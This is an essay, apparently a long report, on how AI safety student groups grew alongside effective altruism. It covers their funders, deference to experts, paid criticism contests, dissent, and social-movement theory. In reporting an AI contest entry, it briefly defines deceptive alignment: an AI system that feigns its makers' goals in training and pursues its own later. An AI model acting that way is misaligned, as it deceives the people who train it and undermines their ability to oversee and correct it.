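The first AI safety student groups borrowed the reading-course format from effective altruism (EA) groups. An early guide, *AI safety university groups*, recommends a course such as AGI Safety Fundamentals. That course had attracted dozens of participants at several universities, including many whom a general EA group would not have reached. Students too busy to run a course could advertise an online one from EA Cambridge. BlueDot Impact later maintained the curriculum, and many groups built their own reading lists from it.

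Organisers from 13 groups compared their methods in *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide from about 2024. Most thought an introductory course should last about seven weeks. They recommended having students read during the session, on paper and preferably with dinner provided, because few did the reading at home. They also favoured accepting fewer than half of applicants where enough people applied. Groups that ran their own research projects had mixed success at best, so organisers tended to send members to outside programmes such as SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, and MATS, a more advanced research fellowship.

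The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that helps students start groups, names MIT AI Alignment, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and Berkeley's BASIS among the most successful. All three began by reading papers together. Groups also exist outside the United States, including one at Oxford. The directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists others in Buenos Aires and at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile.

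The main supporter of AI safety student groups is Kairos, which came out of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In 2024 CEA tried mentoring AI safety groups alongside EA ones. It then hired Agustín Covarrubias to develop the work, and in August he and Neav Topaz left to run it as a separate organisation so that CEA could concentrate on principles-first groups. The next year Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university groups and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced a programme that combined this money with Kairos's mentoring. Pathfinder pays for a group's activities and can pay graduate students for their time. Groups can also use the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another non-profit, as their legal sponsor.

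In summer 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years (Kairos, 2026). That is $25 million a year, more than CEA spent on everything it ran in 2025, though Kairos will also use the money for SPAR, workshops and an incubator for new organisations.

The table gives the latest available counts.

| | EA groups | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 66 mentored by CEA, autumn 2024 | About 70 worldwide, about 2024 |
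| Organisers with central support | 97, autumn 2024 | 65 at 51 universities, autumn 2025; over 100 a semester by summer 2026 |
| Countries with supported organisers | 25 | 11, autumn 2025 |
| People finishing an introductory course in 2025 | About 935 at groups CEA supports | No published total |

These figures are not directly comparable, because 66 is the number of groups that one organisation helped, while 70 is an estimate of all existing groups. In summer 2026 the Seeding Initiative found an AI safety group at only 37 of the top 100 American universities.

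### Has one replaced the other?

The organisers of the 13 groups say that many of the 70 or so AI safety groups began as offshoots of EA groups and then became more independent. One recent graduate told MacAskill that in their last two years at university the AI safety group had been far livelier than the EA group. They thought the EA group attracted people who liked to discuss ideas, while the AI safety group attracted people who wanted to act on them. If other students felt the same, an EA group could lose its best organisers and continue in name only.

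It is hard to tell what happened on a particular campus. At Stanford, for example, the EA student group faded and at least one of its former leaders switched to AI safety. That organiser helped set up MIT AI Alignment and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports AI safety work around Harvard and MIT. The organiser concluded in *AI safety field building vs EA CB* that building up AI safety generally does more good than building up EA, for people who can do either well. The Centre for Effective Altruism made Stanford one of ten universities that received extra help from summer 2024, and counted its EA group among those it revived in 2025.

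But student groups also fade because their leaders graduate. CEA found that poor handovers regularly damage EA groups, and AI safety organisers report the same problem. To show that AI safety displaced EA at Stanford, one would need to know whether the students who might have run the EA group ran an AI safety group there instead. The organiser's move to Massachusetts doesn't show whether they did, and the EA group was not permanently replaced, since it came back within a few years.

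The ten universities in CEA's programme were Stanford, Harvard, Yale, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. At least five of them (Harvard, MIT, Berkeley, Chicago and Oxford) have had an AI safety group as well as an EA group. Pennsylvania appears to have had only an EA group, because the Seeding Initiative included it in its 2026 list of places to start an AI safety group.

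EA groups at these ten universities also grew while AI safety was booming. In 2025, 235 students finished the introductory course, up from 113 in 2024, and the number CEA considers highly engaged rose from 36 to 84. At the other groups CEA supports, the number finishing the course rose only from about 650 to about 700. CEA was giving the ten universities unusual amounts of help, so it's unclear how their EA groups would have fared without it. Still, the figures show that an EA group can grow on a campus with a strong AI safety group.

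MacAskill's statement therefore plausibly describes where ambitious organisers went between about 2022 and 2024, and where funders now put their money. There is little evidence, however, that EA groups are disappearing, and MacAskill said he did not know the details of local groups.

In 2023, replying to the Columbia post, MacAskill worried that AI safety would "end up eating EA" and suggested that the field should have its own movement. Another commenter proposed separate AI safety student groups as one way to do this. But by 2025 MacAskill thought the move from EA groups to AI safety groups was probably a mistake, at least in how far it went. He preferred that universities have both kinds of group, with joint events on how society should prepare for AGI. The best counterargument he had heard was that students are flocking to AI safety now, and a university with only an EA group would miss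 them.

### Who joins, and what becomes of them

AI safety groups can attract computer science students with no interest in charity, and an EA group can attract a future economist who has never thought about AI. Some AI safety groups require applicants to have taken a machine learning course. Most organisers still value motivation. In a poll at a 2024 workshop, nine respondents disagreed that groups should choose for talent over motivation, and three agreed.

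The larger difference is in what members learn. Someone who finishes an EA course has at least encountered the arguments for global health and animal welfare, and has practiced comparing causes a little. Someone who finishes an AI safety course knows much more about how AI systems might go wrong and which policies might help, but may never have considered whether she should spend her career on AI. This narrower focus is efficient if she has already decided to work on AI. But it hurts other causes if she would have chosen one of them, and it hurts AI safety if comparing causes would have helped her choose between research projects. MacAskill would like AI safety groups to cover his newer causes too.

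The most specific evidence on careers comes from Kairos, which identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organisations after using its programmes. An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff checked each result by hand. Eighty people would be about 7 percent of the estimated 1,100 who worked full time in the field in 2025. But the 80 include people from SPAR, which also takes people who have left university, so the student groups' share is unknown. Kairos believes its programmes were the main reason a large fraction of the 80 took these jobs. It bases this on surveys before and after each programme, and on the fact that many of the 80 had dealt with no other AI safety organisation. It did not compare them with similar people who had not taken part.

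Kairos also reports that its most promising participants now begin useful work within five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. MacAskill had assumed three years for a typical student. His estimate and Kairos's new one could both be right, because Kairos considered only the participants it rated highest, perhaps the top 30 percent of Pathfinder fellows and the top 10 percent of SPAR participants.

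The Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. Few AI safety groups were more than two years old in 2023, so most of the respondents had probably belonged to EA groups. The survey is therefore better evidence that EA groups led people into work on catastrophic risks, including AI, than that AI safety groups did. CEA counts EA group members who become highly engaged, about 360 in 2025, but does not report how many went into each cause.

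### Steering students towards AI

The president of Columbia's effective altruism group stepped down after a year and left the movement. His main complaint was that groups like his claimed to teach students to compare causes but produced people who put AI first. At a San Francisco retreat, nearly everyone told him that AI safety mattered most, and he had no time to look up counterarguments. He went home convinced, and found that other EAs rewarded him socially for saying so. When he later had doubts, they expected him to justify them, though nobody had asked him to justify his earlier belief.

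He thought the course had the same effect. Facilitators presented AI as an emergency, and in the final discussion some answered any criticism of EA with a lecture in its defence. Students drawn to global health then drifted away, and those who had liked the weeks on AI stayed to teach the next intake. He called his account of the course exaggerated and suspected that he overrated the facilitators' influence, since the students who became most involved may have arrived with similar views.

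Some of his evidence was weak. Of five students he had taught, two named AI as the most pressing problem, two chose global health and one chose climate change. It troubled him that neither of the two who chose AI had a background in it. Commenters replied that two out of five hardly amounted to groupthink, and that nobody expects a student to study climate science before worrying about the climate. The retreat is the more serious example, because a belief formed in a few days among people who all agree is worth re-examining even if it is true.

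Jessica McCurdy, who then led CEA's university team, answered that the team shared many of these worries. She said it most often refused to support a group because the organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. She defended retreats as a rare chance to think about large questions, and added that people should have friends outside EA to return to. In 2024 she and the Uni Groups Team published a guide to the pitfalls of building university groups.

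CEA made practical changes as well. The former president had received what he called an outrageous sum for running a student club, and he proposed paying only organisers who needed the money. McCurdy said CEA had already stopped paying its own stipends by default and held back part of each one until the organiser had done the work. Late in 2023 it ended guaranteed stipends for organisers of new groups. A year later the Uni Groups Team cancelled its winter retreat for organisers (Uni Groups Team, 2024, *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes*). CEA justified both decisions by saying it could do more good with the money and staff time elsewhere, and did not concede that the critic was right.

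### Openness in AI safety groups

An AI safety group avoids one of these problems, since nobody joins it expecting an open-minded comparison of causes. Its organisers can still present disputed forecasts as settled, and its programme has no weeks on malaria or animals that might lead students to think other problems matter more. A belief that time is short can also push students into drastic choices. Kairos reports that more people are making "highly risky" moves into AI safety, including dropping out of university. It treats these moves as a reason to invest more in students, because they help explain why its best participants start work so soon. Students who leave without a degree bear most of the consequences if AI progresses slowly or they can't find a job.

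Most organisers want to be open about their subject. At the 2024 workshop, nine agreed that advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risks, and almost nobody disagreed. But eight rejected a claim that outreach should be as truthful as possible, "including being ~doomy", and three or four accepted it. That vote is hard to interpret, because someone could reject the gloom and still want to be truthful. In Buenos Aires, one organiser described playing down catastrophe at first and introducing it gradually through the readings. A physics professor who had come to learn about bias in her research found out only then how much more the subject covered.

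AI safety groups are less open about their ties to EA, and first-year students at their meetings are unlikely to know about these ties. Nine organisers at the workshop thought it unwise to hold social events with the campus EA club, because they worried about EA's reputation and about losing students who liked only one of the two subjects. Three or four thought it fine. Yet Kairos, which gets its money largely from the main EA funder, may provide the organisers' mentor and budget. *Pathfinder Fellowship*, a page on EA's website, has also advertised Kairos's fellowship for organisers as a way to become more involved in EA.

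The Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, could make it less obvious how a student group began. Its staff plan to search for capable students, persuade them to found groups, and perhaps do some of the early organising themselves or through volunteers from other universities. The staff announced these plans and Kairos published its grant, so neither is hiding the arrangement. A group could inform people who haven't looked it up with one line on its sign-up form. The workshop's organisers voted on 21 claims about how to run an AI safety group, none of which was about telling members who funds it.

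## Deference, criticism contests and dissent

The former president of Columbia's EA group put AI first because people at a retreat did, and other members may have come to the view the same way. Surveys show that the most engaged members are the most likely to rank AI first, but not how they reached that view. Some have studied the arguments for years, while others believe it because people they trust do, which philosophers call deference.

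Insiders have long worried about deference. In March 2020, 80,000 Hours published anonymous interviews about the movement's flaws, and one complaint was that longtermism had "become a status symbol" (quoted from Longterm Wiki's copy). *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) quotes MacAskill's warning to EA Global that year that other social movements had turned into clubs with beliefs that everyone held, and that it would be very bad if people in EA had to believe certain things to get funding. These are impressions, and nobody has measured how common deference is. The firmest evidence is that CEA's university team has turned student groups away because of it.

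### When deference makes sense

In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel called it reasonable to defer to others about AI risk, especially for someone who knows little about AI or has spent little time on the arguments. A student who has read about the subject for eight weeks is unlikely to understand it better than someone who has worked on it for ten years. But if she defers, she needs to know how many people reached their view independently, which is easy to misjudge.

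Suppose ten people each tell an observer that the risk of catastrophe from AI is 20 percent. Two of them worked it out for themselves, and the other eight took the figure from one well-known researcher. The observer has heard ten opinions based on only three people's estimates.

If anyone who estimates the risk alone is typically off by 9 percentage points, averaging ten separate estimates would cut the typical error to about 2.8 points (9 divided by the square root of 10), and averaging the three real estimates would cut it to 5.2. The observer who averages all ten answers has a typical error of 7.3 points, because the researcher's figure counts eight times. That is not much better than asking one person, yet she thinks her error is 2.8. If the researcher then finds a mistake and drops to 2 percent, and the people who deferred to him follow, that one change of mind lowers the average from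 20 percent to 5.6 percent.

If some of the eight checked the researcher's reasoning before repeating his number, their agreement is some evidence for it, though weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be.

### The argument over modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), the movement's best-known defence of deference, argued that people should usually give almost no weight to the view they find most persuasive and should instead follow "an idealised consensus of experts". Lewis thought EAs and rationalists in particular deferred too little. Yudkowsky took the opposite side in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published that autumn, which attacked "modest epistemology" and held that an individual can sometimes see that the experts are wrong. The book prompted *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post that started from a simpler case, in which two equally intelligent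 and well-informed people share basic assumptions and still disagree.

One objection to Lewis is that people have to choose which experts to defer to, and can hardly do so without looking at the arguments. In 2010 the experts on AI might have been the machine learning researchers, who knew the technology, or the few people who had thought hard about its dangers. Karnofsky sided with the first group, as Lewis's rule seems to advise, and later found that most of them had no considered view of the dangers. Lewis could answer that an idealised consensus is what experts would think if they had considered the question. That is a good answer, but nobody can poll experts on what they would think after considering a question they haven't considered.

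Deference can also help each person while hurting the group. A commenter on Lewis's essay described simulations, not yet published, of a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. People announce their guesses one at a time, and each guess blends the speaker's own impression with the average so far. The more weight people give to the average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the right answer.

Suppose ten people guess an object's weight in turn. Their own impressions are typically off by 90 kilograms, and each person after the first averages their impression with the mean of the earlier guesses. The tenth person's guess will typically be off by only 49 kilograms, so deferring made her more accurate. But the average of all ten guesses will typically be off by about 38 kilograms, compared with 28 if everyone had reported only their own impression. Members of a movement can avoid this loss of accuracy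 by giving two figures when they discuss AI, one for their own impression and one that takes other people's views into account.

Many people in AI safety gave Yudkowsky's estimates extra weight because he had worried about AI before almost anyone else. In his post, Garfinkel challenged this by listing predictions Yudkowsky had gotten wrong. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to threaten human extinction soon, had thought his team could build AGI before 2010, and had been confident that AI would advance in a sudden local jump without much computing power. Garfinkel concluded that people should take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously but give his confident probabilities no special weight.

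One commenter replied that deference in big-picture forecasting is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, so readers could correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give his worldview a lot of weight. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much to defer or defended it more explicitly.

### Paying for criticism

Vaintrob and her co-organisers feared that a culture of "over-deference" would replace EA's habit of questioning as the movement grew, so they paid people to criticise EA. A year later Open Philanthropy ran a contest about its own beliefs on AI.

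| | Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, 2022 | AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme | Open Philanthropy |
| What entrants had to do | Criticise EA's ideas, organisations or practices | Give new reasons to revise the funder's views on when transformative AI will come and how dangerous it will be |
| Entries | 341 | 135 |
| Prizes | $120,000 for 31 entries | $225,000 for six entries |
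| Largest award | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The 2022 judges asked how much each entry had changed their minds about something important. The panel as first announced included three CEA employees, a member of CEA's board, and Robinson, then chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. Judges were supposed to stand aside when they had a conflict of interest. Vaintrob and colleagues also offered a possible $100,000 prize for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment", but nobody won it.

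Alex Bates, who described himself as an outsider to the movement, won the largest award for two papers on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models. He rebuilt the models and criticised GiveWell for not analysing how uncertain its results were. The judges admired the work but weren't sure it should change which charities GiveWell recommended.

Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a standard reference on when AGI might arrive. The report used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power AGI would need. Lin argued that the kind of AI system in use in 2022 might not scale up to AGI. She also objected that nobody could specify the set of possible programs that a search imitating evolution would have to cover. The other $20,000 prize went to Lukas Gloor, for a paper on the ethics of creating new people.

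The entry with the clearest practical effect won only $1,000. In it, Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell had not properly allowed for the benefits of deworming children fading over time. GiveWell agreed that this made deworming less cost-effective, and said an earlier correction would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants.

### Did the prizes go to agreeable critics?

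The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the 2022 contest invited criticism of EA's tactics but discouraged criticism of its foundations. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* he praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, then listed 21 assumptions he thought they took for granted, most of which he disagreed with. He asked why the organisers wanted entries to be constructive and to suggest a realistic action. If the aim was to change judges' minds, he argued, the judges could report whether their minds had changed. He thought each further requirement would screen out some critics, most likely those who considered the whole project mistaken and had no small improvement to offer.

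The judges gave Mowshowitz $1,000 for the post. He later called it largely a failed experiment that had not changed minds, and said that winning a lesser prize in a sense proved its point. Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000, called this habit of absorbing criticism "EA judo", in which an effective altruist answers a valid objection by saying that it will help EA become more effective, so that every criticism strengthens the case for EA.

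Scott Alexander had already argued roughly the reverse. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he had expected someone to claim that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off criticism of their whole outlook, and had written his article to make the opposite case. It is easier to applaud a speaker who says the entire system is rotten than one who says that a particular grant was a mistake, because nobody has to do anything about the first criticism.

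A judge who read 170 of the entries offered another defence in *What I learned from the criticism contest*. He thought fundamental criticism rarely moves people when they read it, but makes them notice a problem slightly sooner the next time it comes up. After about three years, they have changed without remembering why. This may be true, but it could be used to defend almost any choice of winners. He also complained that nearly all the academic papers submitted criticised a version of EA from before its turn to longtermism.

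The results support neither side completely. The $5,000 winners included entries on sensitive subjects, such as a critique of CEA, which helped to run the contest, and a review of $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform. But "The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest", a pseudonymous entry, won no prize. It warned that depending on Bankman-Fried's money gave the movement reasons to avoid judging him. Bankman-Fried was paying for the prizes, and his company failed weeks after the judges announced the winners.

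One judge later said that this essay deserved attention even though it had not won a prize. Readers of *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* disagreed about whether the essay had been concrete enough. It did not say that customers' money was missing, so it could not have exposed the fraud, but it could have led someone to ask more questions.

Another judge, who described himself as left-leaning and outside the movement's usual ethics, liked Nielsen's suggestion of a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA. Comparing the two panels' choices would have shown how much the judges' shared outlook affected the result.

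### Did Open Philanthropy change its mind about AI?

Open Philanthropy announced its plan for a contest ten days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, partly so that people who had begun work for the Future Fund's cancelled prizes could publish it. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) lists six winning entries, most of which gave reasons to worry less. David Wheaton, for example, put the default chance of "deceptive alignment" below 1 percent. A deceptively aligned AI system pretends to share its makers' goals in training and pursues its own later.

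Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a $50,000 prize for an argument from interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so interest rates should be higher. Since long-term rates were not unusually high, either investors were wrong or transformative AI was not close. Some commenters thought it obvious that markets had not considered AGI. Another pointed out that the prospect of AGI might make people more eager to invest, which would push rates down. The argument is fairly good evidence of what investors believed, but it matters much less if they had not thought about the question.

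Bates won again, this time $25,000, for combining many people's estimates of AI risk in a way that gave a low total. His method raises a problem for anyone who wants to defer to a whole group, because the result depends on how the estimates are averaged. If one expert says 0.1 percent and another says 20, the ordinary average is about 10 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used, gives about 1.6 percent. Jaime Sevilla defended the second method because it has scored better on forecasts of other complex events and because ordinary averaging gives a few high estimates too much weight. He thought the real flaw was treating each stage of the forecast as independent of the others.

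Open Philanthropy gave a further $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament on existential risk, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. In the tournament, people with strong forecasting records put the risk much lower than specialists did.

A commenter asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Jason Schukraft, who announced the results, replied that staff held varied opinions, and that even among the judges he wouldn't say the entries had moved views "a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the funder, since the contest had asked for challenges. When asked for specific changes of mind, Open Philanthropy gave none in that discussion. Its staff may have had good reasons to reject the arguments, but entrants who didn't know those reasons couldn't tell which of their points had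 failed. Mowshowitz predicted that almost nobody would know what to do with the results. Another commenter worried that readers would defer to the funder's taste and treat the winning essays as the best work on the subject, even though Schukraft had warned them not to.

### Dissent outside the contests

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They thought the field paid too little attention to differences in people's values, to uncertainty, and to the danger of taking extreme action in the name of preventing a catastrophe. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer described existential risk as a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs".

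When the paper came out, Cremer and Kemp wrote that it had cost them sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors. They said senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, mainly because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, and the published version was the 28th. Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical, so they had invited some of the resistance. They also thanked the many EAs who had argued with them respectfully, and said they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified.

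MacAskill replied that it pained him to hear this, and offered to fund critical work on EA and longtermism. This is only their account, and they did not name the scholars. But fear of losing funding can stop people from publishing even if the funder would never have punished them.

Cremer and Kemp wanted whistleblower protection, open records of leaders' meetings and funding decisions, smaller funding bodies, and some bottom-up control over how money was distributed. A later reply on the forum, listed in Critiques of EA (2023), was titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". That is a fair answer to the last two proposals, since Moskovitz and Tuna can spend their fortune as they choose. It is a weaker objection to whistleblower protection or publishing the reasons for decisions, which would leave donors in control.

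In January 2023, about ten anonymous EAs went further in *Doing EA Better*, a text of more than 20,000 words that distinguished "shallow" critiques from "deep" ones. A shallow critique might say that the movement should rate one programme 12 percent higher. A deep one challenges a basic belief or a powerful person, and the group thought EA was remarkably resistant to those. *Doing EA Better* also argued that EAs who called someone "value-aligned" usually meant that the person accepted a package of views including longtermism and a particular approach to existential risk. People can want to do the most good without accepting that package. If grantmakers hire and fund people who already agree with them, the resulting agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

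The group, which called itself ConcernedEAs, said it would stay anonymous until it saw hard-to-fake proof that deep criticism didn't harm people's careers. Readers asked for examples of work that fear had suppressed. The group answered that such work never appears. That is true, but it makes the claim of suppression very hard to check.

Some evidence counts against a general chill on criticism. In April 2022 George Rosenfeld warned, under his own name, that lavish spending was harming the movement's image and thinking. Forum readers have given the warning 563 points, according to EA Forum's *Criticism of effective altruism culture*. The philosopher David Thorstad has also criticised the movement under his own name. His entry in the 2022 contest, which challenged the case for putting extinction first, won $1,000.

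Thorstad argues that if humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, it can expect to complete four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, a gain of only one century. The gain is vast only if the risk is high now and will soon fall to almost nothing. People who put AI first often believe this because they think a well-controlled AI would protect humanity from other dangers, but they have to defend that further claim. Thorstad later published other critiques, including "Against the singularity hypothesis", which *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk* lists with his blog.

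### Critics who need the funders' money

Thorstad could publish as an academic philosopher, whereas *Doing EA Better* was written anonymously and unpaid, mostly by people who had precarious, grant-dependent jobs or were living on savings. Open Philanthropy and FTX had together provided nearly all the funding for some kinds of work on existential risk. The writers believed funders who said they valued pluralism, but doubted that a strongly critical applicant would get a grant, because few such projects seemed to succeed and grantmakers seemed to think alike.

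A funder that wants to hear criticism can reduce this fear by paying for it, and Open Philanthropy sometimes has. In December 2022, after the tournament whose results challenged its views, it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute. The grant is much better evidence of openness than a prize, because it pays salaries. In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded $300,000 in prizes for challenges to its views on AI, which was less than 1 percent of its technical AI safety grants in 2024.

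The difference affects which arguments people develop. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can make a career of working out why, while a doubter may write one essay and go back to another job. After ten years the first side will have more arguments and better answers to objections, even if both began with equally good cases. A newcomer who reads everything with an open mind and defers to nobody can still be misled by this imbalance.

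The problem may grow with Anthropic's money. In December 2025, *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025) reminded the forum of an argument that the FTX collapse had cut short. In April 2022 one member had written that people were boasting online about pretending to care about EA causes to get grants. If stating a belief can earn someone $10,000, others can infer less from the statement about what that person thinks.

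### The record on AI

Deferring to a small group is less of a mistake if the group has usually been right. The Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times and Matthews both credit effective altruists with foreseeing AI's progress. In 2016 Karnofsky was planning for transformative AI within 20 years, when few people outside the field discussed the possibility. Members who trusted him and the writers who had persuaded him were better prepared for the next decade than those who trusted the average commentator.

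The editorial did not list the predictions it had in mind, and people tend to remember the successes. A fair record would score every dated forecast by the movement's leading figures, including the failures. Garfinkel's list is a start on that record for Yudkowsky, who was right that AI would matter enormously but wrong about how much computing power it would need. That error matters because part of his case for alarm was that a small team might make a sudden leap that nobody else could match.

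Predicting the speed of AI progress correctly is also only weak evidence of being right about its danger. Suppose that in 2016 a member trusted two people equally, and one gave an 80 percent chance of very rapid progress over the next decade while the other gave 20 percent. Progress was rapid, so she should now give the first person's view on that subject four times as much weight. If the first also put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the second at 1 percent, events so far have done little to show which is right. The incidents of 2026 raise the odds that the first understands how AI systems go wrong, but neither estimate can be tested until people have lived with far more powerful AI for some time.

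Trusting people's forecasts about AI is also a poor reason to trust their judgement of a donor. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Doing EA Better*, remarked that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had foreseen the existential risk to the fund itself. He doubted that people who missed a danger so close to them could predict more distant ones. Professional investors with far more to lose missed it too, so the failure was not unique to effective altruists. But many members had taken the leaders' association with Bankman-Fried as a sign that someone had vetted him.

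## Effective altruism compared with other social movements

Effective altruism (EA) is about fifteen years old, too young for its own history to show what will become of it. Older movements offer some guidance on three possible futures. EA could keep AI safety as one of its causes, the two could separate, or EA could be absorbed into AI safety, with little left of its other work.

### Money and organisers

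Sociologists used to explain a movement mainly by the grievances of the people it represented. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to support a movement, and that movements depend on whether organisers can find money, workers and powerful backers. Older Americans, for example, needed help with medical bills long before they campaigned for Medicare. They formed groups only after a bill had reached Congress, when a lobby created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised them.

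McCarthy and Zald call people who support a movement without expecting to benefit "conscience constituents". Most of EA's supporters are of this kind, since donors do not need the malaria nets they fund, and the hens and future people EA tries to help cannot join. People who fear AI do expect to benefit from work on AI safety, but so would everyone else, including people who did nothing. Few people will therefore take on such work on their own unless someone offers them a salary or a career, and EA's funders offered both.

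McCarthy and Zald also distinguish a movement, the people who want a change, from the organisations that pursue it. In 2024 EA's members rated AI and global poverty about equally, but several of its organisations had moved much further towards AI. One would expect this gap if a few donors decide which organisations grow.

The events of November 2022 provide a rough test of the theory. FTX's collapse cost the movement a major funder, and in the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made the danger from AI seem more real to many people. If worry drives activity, engagement with CEA's programmes should have risen, but it fell in 2023 and 2024 while members' ratings of AI went up. The FTX scandal also put people off, so the loss of money was not the only cause of the decline.

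The theory is better at explaining how concern about AI became a profession than how it began, since many EAs were worried about AI before there was much funding. McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial and said it relied heavily on American cases and left-wing organisations. *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, a reading list for a University of Wisconsin sociology course, describes some of their hypotheses as "clearly wrong" and others as "quite useful".

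### New goals for old organisations

In *Social Movement Organizations* (1966), Zald and Roberta Ash had already studied how organisations change. Staff and volunteers often want their organisation to continue after it has reached its goal. The American foundation that fought polio, for instance, turned to birth defects after a vaccine arrived in the 1950s. But Zald and Ash denied that organisations always become more cautious in order to survive. Some become more radical, some close and some split. They thought splits were more likely when supporters came from different backgrounds, or when members could appeal to the movement's doctrine against its leaders.

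A sceptic could say that EA's organisations took up AI to survive, because funding was available for it. This is hard to judge from the change alone, since people following EA's principles would also switch if they found a better cause. Cases in which an organisation gave something up are more informative. CEA let Kairos take over its work with AI safety student groups, and Robinson decided against turning CEA into an AI organisation. Someone who cared only about CEA's survival would probably have kept the student work, which has since attracted a large grant.

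MacAskill's proposal that EA take up newer causes, now that technical AI safety is better supplied, looks more like the polio foundation's change of mission. He may be right about those causes, and taking them up would also give the movement a reason to exist.

EA meets both of Zald and Ash's conditions for a split. Its supporters include both malaria donors and machine learning engineers, and they regularly cite its principles when they criticize its leaders.

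### What one movement passes to another

One movement can influence another without merging with it. In *Social Movement Spillover* (1994), David Meyer and Nancy Whittier traced how feminists influenced the American peace movement of the 1980s through coalitions, shared members, overlapping communities and changes feminists had made to the wider political environment. Peace groups adopted feminist ideas and ways of organising, and more women became leaders in the movement.

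AI safety has drawn heavily on EA's methods and people. Its student groups copied EA's reading courses, and former staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism run the AI safety organization Kairos. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and others, examines web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It argues that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, choose a career through a forum, and join an AI company where she reads research from the same community.

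They chose four practices in which EAs were already prominent, so it is not surprising that they found EA's ideas there. Their description shows how the community works, but not how much of AI safety lies outside it. To measure that, researchers could randomly sample safety papers and ask each author how they came to the subject. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of losing control of machines to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, so the worry does not depend on EA.

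Ahmed also criticizes the field. According to the notes for the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she sees a community that keeps recreating its own sense of urgency, much of which comes from American hostility to China. The Trump administration makes nearly the opposite complaint, that AI safety helps China.

### Rule by a few

Robert Michels belonged to the German Social Democrats, a party committed to democracy, and in *Political Parties* (1911) he explained why a few officials ran it anyway. A large party needs full-time staff. These staff learn how the party works, control its newspapers and depend on their jobs, so ordinary members struggle to replace them. Michels thought this happened in every large organisation. Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues later found an exception in an American printers' union, where two rival parties regularly voted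 each other out of office.

EA's leaders and members want different things, as the 2024 surveys showed. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) makes the most detailed academic case that an inner circle runs the movement. Gleiberman observed EA's online spaces for four years without taking part, and based her paper on 4,836 texts, including 849 from the movement's forum. She also traced grants and recovered deleted web pages. She did not interview members because she expected them to be less candid with her than with each other.

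Gleiberman concludes that EA has always talked to the public about malaria nets while its committed members discussed AI and extinction. CEA described its recruitment as a funnel, and she thinks poverty was the cause that drew people in. Her best evidence is what insiders wrote. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can advised that the future 80,000 Hours should "talk about lives saved with their public face" and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA". Others objected, including Jan Kulveit, who ran a summer programme on rationality and said, with admitted exaggeration, that the arrangement resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

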